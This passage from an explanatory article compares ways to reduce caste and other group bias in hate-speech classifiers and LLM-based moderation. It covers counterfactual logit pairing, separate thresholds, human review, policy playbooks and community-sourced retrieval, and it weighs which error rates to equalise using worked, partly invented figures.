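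Reweighting also produced more confident mistakes. The share of harmless comments about Muslims that scored above 0.9 rose from 0.5% to 5.4%. These percentages are consistent with a rise from 1 comment to 11 out of about 200, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But a platform that automatically removed everything above 0.9 would have removed more of these comments after reweighting than before. Hindus appeared in fewer than 50 test comments, so Surana left them out of the results.

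### Penalising different scores for swapped names

The penalty that Garg, Perot and colleagues tested, called counterfactual logit pairing, builds a swap test into training. For each comment that contains a listed term, the program creates a version with another term and adds a penalty if the classifier scores the two differently:

training loss = ordinary loss + λ × |logit of the original − logit of the swapped version|

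The ordinary loss measures how far the score is from the human label. A logit is the number that the classifier converts into a score between 0 and 1, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For the sentences about gay and straight people, which scored 0.98 and 0.02:

logit for "gay" = ln(0.98 ÷ 0.02) = 3.9

logit for "straight" = ln(0.02 ÷ 0.98) = −3.9

penalty when λ is 1 = 7.8

A harmless sentence scored 0.98 has an ordinary loss of −ln(0.02), or 3.9, so the penalty here is twice that. Training reduces the total by moving the two scores closer together, while the ordinary loss moves both towards the correct label.

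With the penalty weight λ set to 5, the average difference between swapped versions of harmless comments fell from 0.140 to 0.002. Adding swapped copies to the training data reduced it only to 0.127. The penalty barely changed overall accuracy. For names outside the training list, however, it reduced the difference only from 0.091 to 0.076, so a caste that the developers left off the list would benefit little.

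Equal scores are also wrong when a word is a slur for only one group. Garg, Perot and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which is an insult in a way that "That's so straight" isn't. "You Chamar!" and "You Brahmin!" differ in much the same way. Suppose a good classifier would score them 0.9 and 0.2, and the threshold for flagging is 0.5. If the penalty forces both scores to 0.55, the classifier wrongly flags "You Brahmin!" too. If it forces both to 0.4, the classifier misses the casteist slur.

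The researchers found this kind of error. With λ at 5, the penalised classifier missed 83 toxic comments that mentioned an identity and that the original had caught. One researcher judged that in 27 of them, swapping the group would have changed whether the comment was toxic. The penalised classifier caught only 20 that the original had missed.

Even when the team applied the penalty only to harmless comments, the classifier still learned to treat the names as nearly interchangeable, and the difference on toxic comments fell from 0.241 to 0.029. A developer who limited the swaps to sentences like "My neighbour is a Dalit" might therefore still weaken the classifier's response to "You Chamar!".

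### Separate thresholds and human review

An operator who can't retrain a classifier can use a higher threshold for posts that name a group it tends to over-flag. In the earlier set of twelve invented scores, the harmless posts naming Dalits scored 0.30, 0.65 and 0.80, and the abusive ones 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three harmless posts. Raising it to 0.82 for these posts clears all three harmless ones but misses the abusive post at 0.70, and no threshold classifies all six correctly.

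Surana used one set of comments to choose a separate threshold for each group, then tested the thresholds on another set. The gap in error rates between comments that mentioned white people and comments that mentioned no identity hardly changed, from 19.9 points to 19.7. For comments that mentioned Muslims, the gap grew from 9.3 points to 11.2. Surana attributes this to a few harmless comments that score as high as real abuse, so moving the threshold can't separate them. The thresholds may also have been unreliable, since each was probably based on no more than a few hundred comments.

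Abusive users can also exploit a separate threshold. If posts containing "Dalit" need a higher score before the system flags them, someone attacking another group can add the word to get the higher threshold.

With human review, the classifier decides the posts it is most certain about and sends the rest to a person. When Surana's original classifier set aside the 30% of comments it was least certain about, its error rate fell from 5.35% to 0.75% on the comments it still decided. The gap for comments about Muslims shrank from 9.3 points to 3.7, but the gap for comments about white people was still 11.4 points. The classifier was confident in many of those errors, so no reviewer would have seen them.

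Coded casteism could escape review for the same reason. If the classifier scores "What would a quotawala know about surgery?" at 0.02, it treats the remark as almost certainly harmless, and no reviewer sees it. Reviewing 30% of posts is also expensive. A platform with a million posts a day would need 2,500 hours of work daily, at 30 seconds per reviewed post. It could also send reviewers a small random sample of posts that name castes or quotas, whatever their scores. The reviewers would need to know the insults, though, and the sample would include few of the rarest.

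### Better instructions for language models

Rewriting a policy for a language model is much cheaper than retraining a classifier, but the model may not apply the policy equally to all groups. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* tested four models in September 2026 on sentences that differed only in the group they named. One model, Hy4, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. In 22 of the 30 sentence templates where this happened, it classified the attack on women as personal dislike or as aimed at one individual, but labelled the same words an attack on a group when they named a different group.

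Adding a written definition that listed sex as a protected characteristic didn't close the gap. The definition left out immigrants, and one model then missed more hatred against them than it had before. A platform whose policy omits caste could have the same problem, and adding the word "caste" may not be enough to fix it.

The best evidence on an instruction about caste comes from matchmaking. Naik, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Sima AIunty*, had models rate possible marriage partners from 1 to 10 from the viewpoint of someone of a given caste. They then told two models to avoid prejudice, ignore caste labels and refuse to adopt biased viewpoints. The table shows how much higher the models rated same-caste matches than matches between castes:

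| Model and viewpoint | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4, man rating women | 1.61 | 1.08 |
| Llama 4, woman rating men | 1.41 | 0.93 |
| BharatGPT, man rating women | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| BharatGPT, woman rating men | 0.53 | 0.16 |

The instruction reduced Llama's gap by about a third. It had mixed results with BharatGPT, a small model built for Indian languages. Some of the remaining gap may come from the prompt, which still had the model answer as someone of a particular caste from "a traditional family". The paper reports no statistical test of the changes.

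A moderation model needs an instruction to treat harmless mentions of every caste alike but to consider caste when deciding whether a remark is an insult. A model that ignored caste labels couldn't recognise many casteist insults.

More detailed rules can help a model make that distinction. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, left the official policy unchanged and added a "playbook" of rules learned from 240–480 labelled examples. A second model writes these rules based on the first model's mistakes. The first model checks for exceptions before violations and outputs the rule it used, so developers can see which rules fix errors and which cause new ones.

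A playbook for caste might contain these two rules (both invented):

- Exception: allow a post that quotes a casteist insult in order to report it, unless the writer endorses the insult.
- Violation: flag a post that mocks a person for using a quota.

A surgeon's post that says "A patient called me a quotawala" fits the exception, so the model checks no further rules. If the list were unordered, the post might also match the violation rule.

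On two hate speech datasets and one set of contract terms, the playbooks raised macro-F1 by 4.2 to 11.1 points and cut false positives for posts about protected groups by up to 24.1 percentage points. Some of those false positives may have been offensive posts that the model wrongly put in the most serious category, rather than harmless ones. The playbook learns from the labels, so if raters wrongly mark Bahujan slogans as abuse, it may include a rule against them. But Dalit reviewers could read that rule and object to it, which is much harder to do with an association inside a neural network.

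### Asking the people who receive the insults

A language model can also look up explanations written by the people an insult targets. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built with Hindus and the Indigenous Chakma people, two minorities in Bangladesh. Over a month in late 2024, 11 members of each community shared posts they found insensitive and explained why. Most of the Hindu participants were from Scheduled Castes. This produced 132 examples, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.

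When someone enters a post, the system searches this collection for similar passages and gives them to GPT-4 along with the post. GPT-4 writes feedback in one of five roles, such as a teacher, a mediator or a judge. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, doesn't change the model, so contributors can add a new insult to the collection without retraining it. An Indian version could store a note that people use *ke naam par* ("in the name of") to mock Scheduled Castes. The search might also return that note for a harmless post about something done in the name of God, and the model would have to identify it as irrelevant.

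Two community experts each checked feedback that GPT-4 wrote with and without the collection. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the Chakma's home region that they didn't know how little they knew. Without the collection, GPT-4 flagged nothing in the post as insensitive. With it, GPT-4 labelled the remark dismissive, which the Chakma expert thought was more accurate. Neither version of the feedback flagged a vulgar remark about Indigenous women in another post.

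Fifteen people from majority and minority communities then chose which role gave the most useful feedback. Their choices differed between Bengalis and Indigenous people (p = 0.01) but not detectably by religion (p = 0.60). This part of the study compared the roles, so it doesn't show whether users found the communities' explanations helpful.

The researchers tested Mod-Guide on posts from the same collection it was searching, so it could often find an explanation of the very post it was judging. The results are therefore a poor guide to how it would handle new posts. The study also included no set of harmless posts and measured no error rates. One statement it examined, "Hindus should not worship idols", is a religious opinion that many Hindus may find hurtful. A similar system for caste could easily start treating every argument against reservation as insensitive. That would matter less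 in a tool that advises writers, like Mod-Guide, than in one that removes posts.

### Which errors should be equal?

Even with a good remedy, a platform has to decide what to equalise. Reichert and colleagues used equality of odds, which requires each group to have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. This can be hard to achieve. At its strongest setting, the penalty on swapped names cut the average gap between groups in false positive rates from 8.4 points to 4.1, but widened the gap in false negative rates from 8.2 to 11.2.

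People who want to equalise false positives first can argue that when a platform removes a harmless post, the platform itself harms the writer. The writer may be a Dalit describing her own family, and she may have little hope of winning an appeal. If a platform flags 12% of harmless posts naming Dalits and 4% of those naming Brahmins, it makes it harder to talk about Dalits, including discrimination against them.

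One argument for equalising false negatives is that people who receive abuse can't avoid it by writing more carefully, and some will leave the platform. In the 2021 Hindi tests, most of Perspective's mistakes about Dalits were probably missed abuse, so equalising its false positives would have done very little for Dalits.

Often the same community benefits from one choice and pays for it. Suppose 10,000 posts name Dalits, 9,000 of them harmless and 1,000 abusive. A higher threshold cuts the false positive rate from 12% to 4%, but raises the false negative rate from 20% to 35%. (These figures are invented.)

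harmless posts saved = 9,000 × (0.12 − 0.04) = 720

extra abusive posts left up = 1,000 × (0.35 − 0.20) = 150

720 ÷ 150 = 4.8

The change is worthwhile only if a missed abusive post does less than 4.8 times as much harm as a wrongful removal. A Dalit journalist whose reports keep disappearing and a Dalit student who gets daily insults could reasonably disagree about how the two harms compare. Most of the abuse probably targets Dalits, while many of the 720 writers won't be Dalits.

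Some people would equalise neither rate. One reason is that equal error rates can still look unfair from another angle. Suppose 20% of posts naming Dalits are abusive and 5% of those naming Brahmins are, and the classifier has the same error rates for both:

| | Posts naming Dalits | Posts naming Brahmins |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive posts | 2,000 | 500 |
| Harmless posts | 8,000 | 9,500 |
| Abuse correctly flagged (80%) | 1,600 | 400 |
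| Harmless posts wrongly flagged (5%) | 400 | 475 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 20% | 54% |

More than half the flagged posts about Brahmins are harmless, so the people who wrote them could say the system is biased against them. Changing the thresholds to make the values in the last row equal would make the error rates unequal.

A platform could instead give each error a weight and minimise the weighted total. It might follow the principle of the Atrocities Act and give missed abuse of Dalits a higher weight, on the grounds that such abuse supports exclusion and violence. Critics could reply that a private company shouldn't rank people's injuries by caste. But using equal weights isn't neutral either, because it means treating the same words as equally harmful to everyone.

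Equal error rates are also a poor goal on their own, since a platform can reach them by treating everyone worse. Reichert and colleagues' rebalanced network came closer to equal false positives across the two kinds of comment, but it produced far more false positives for both. A platform could guard against this by setting a maximum for each error rate in every group it can measure, and narrowing the gaps only in ways that keep every rate below its maximum.
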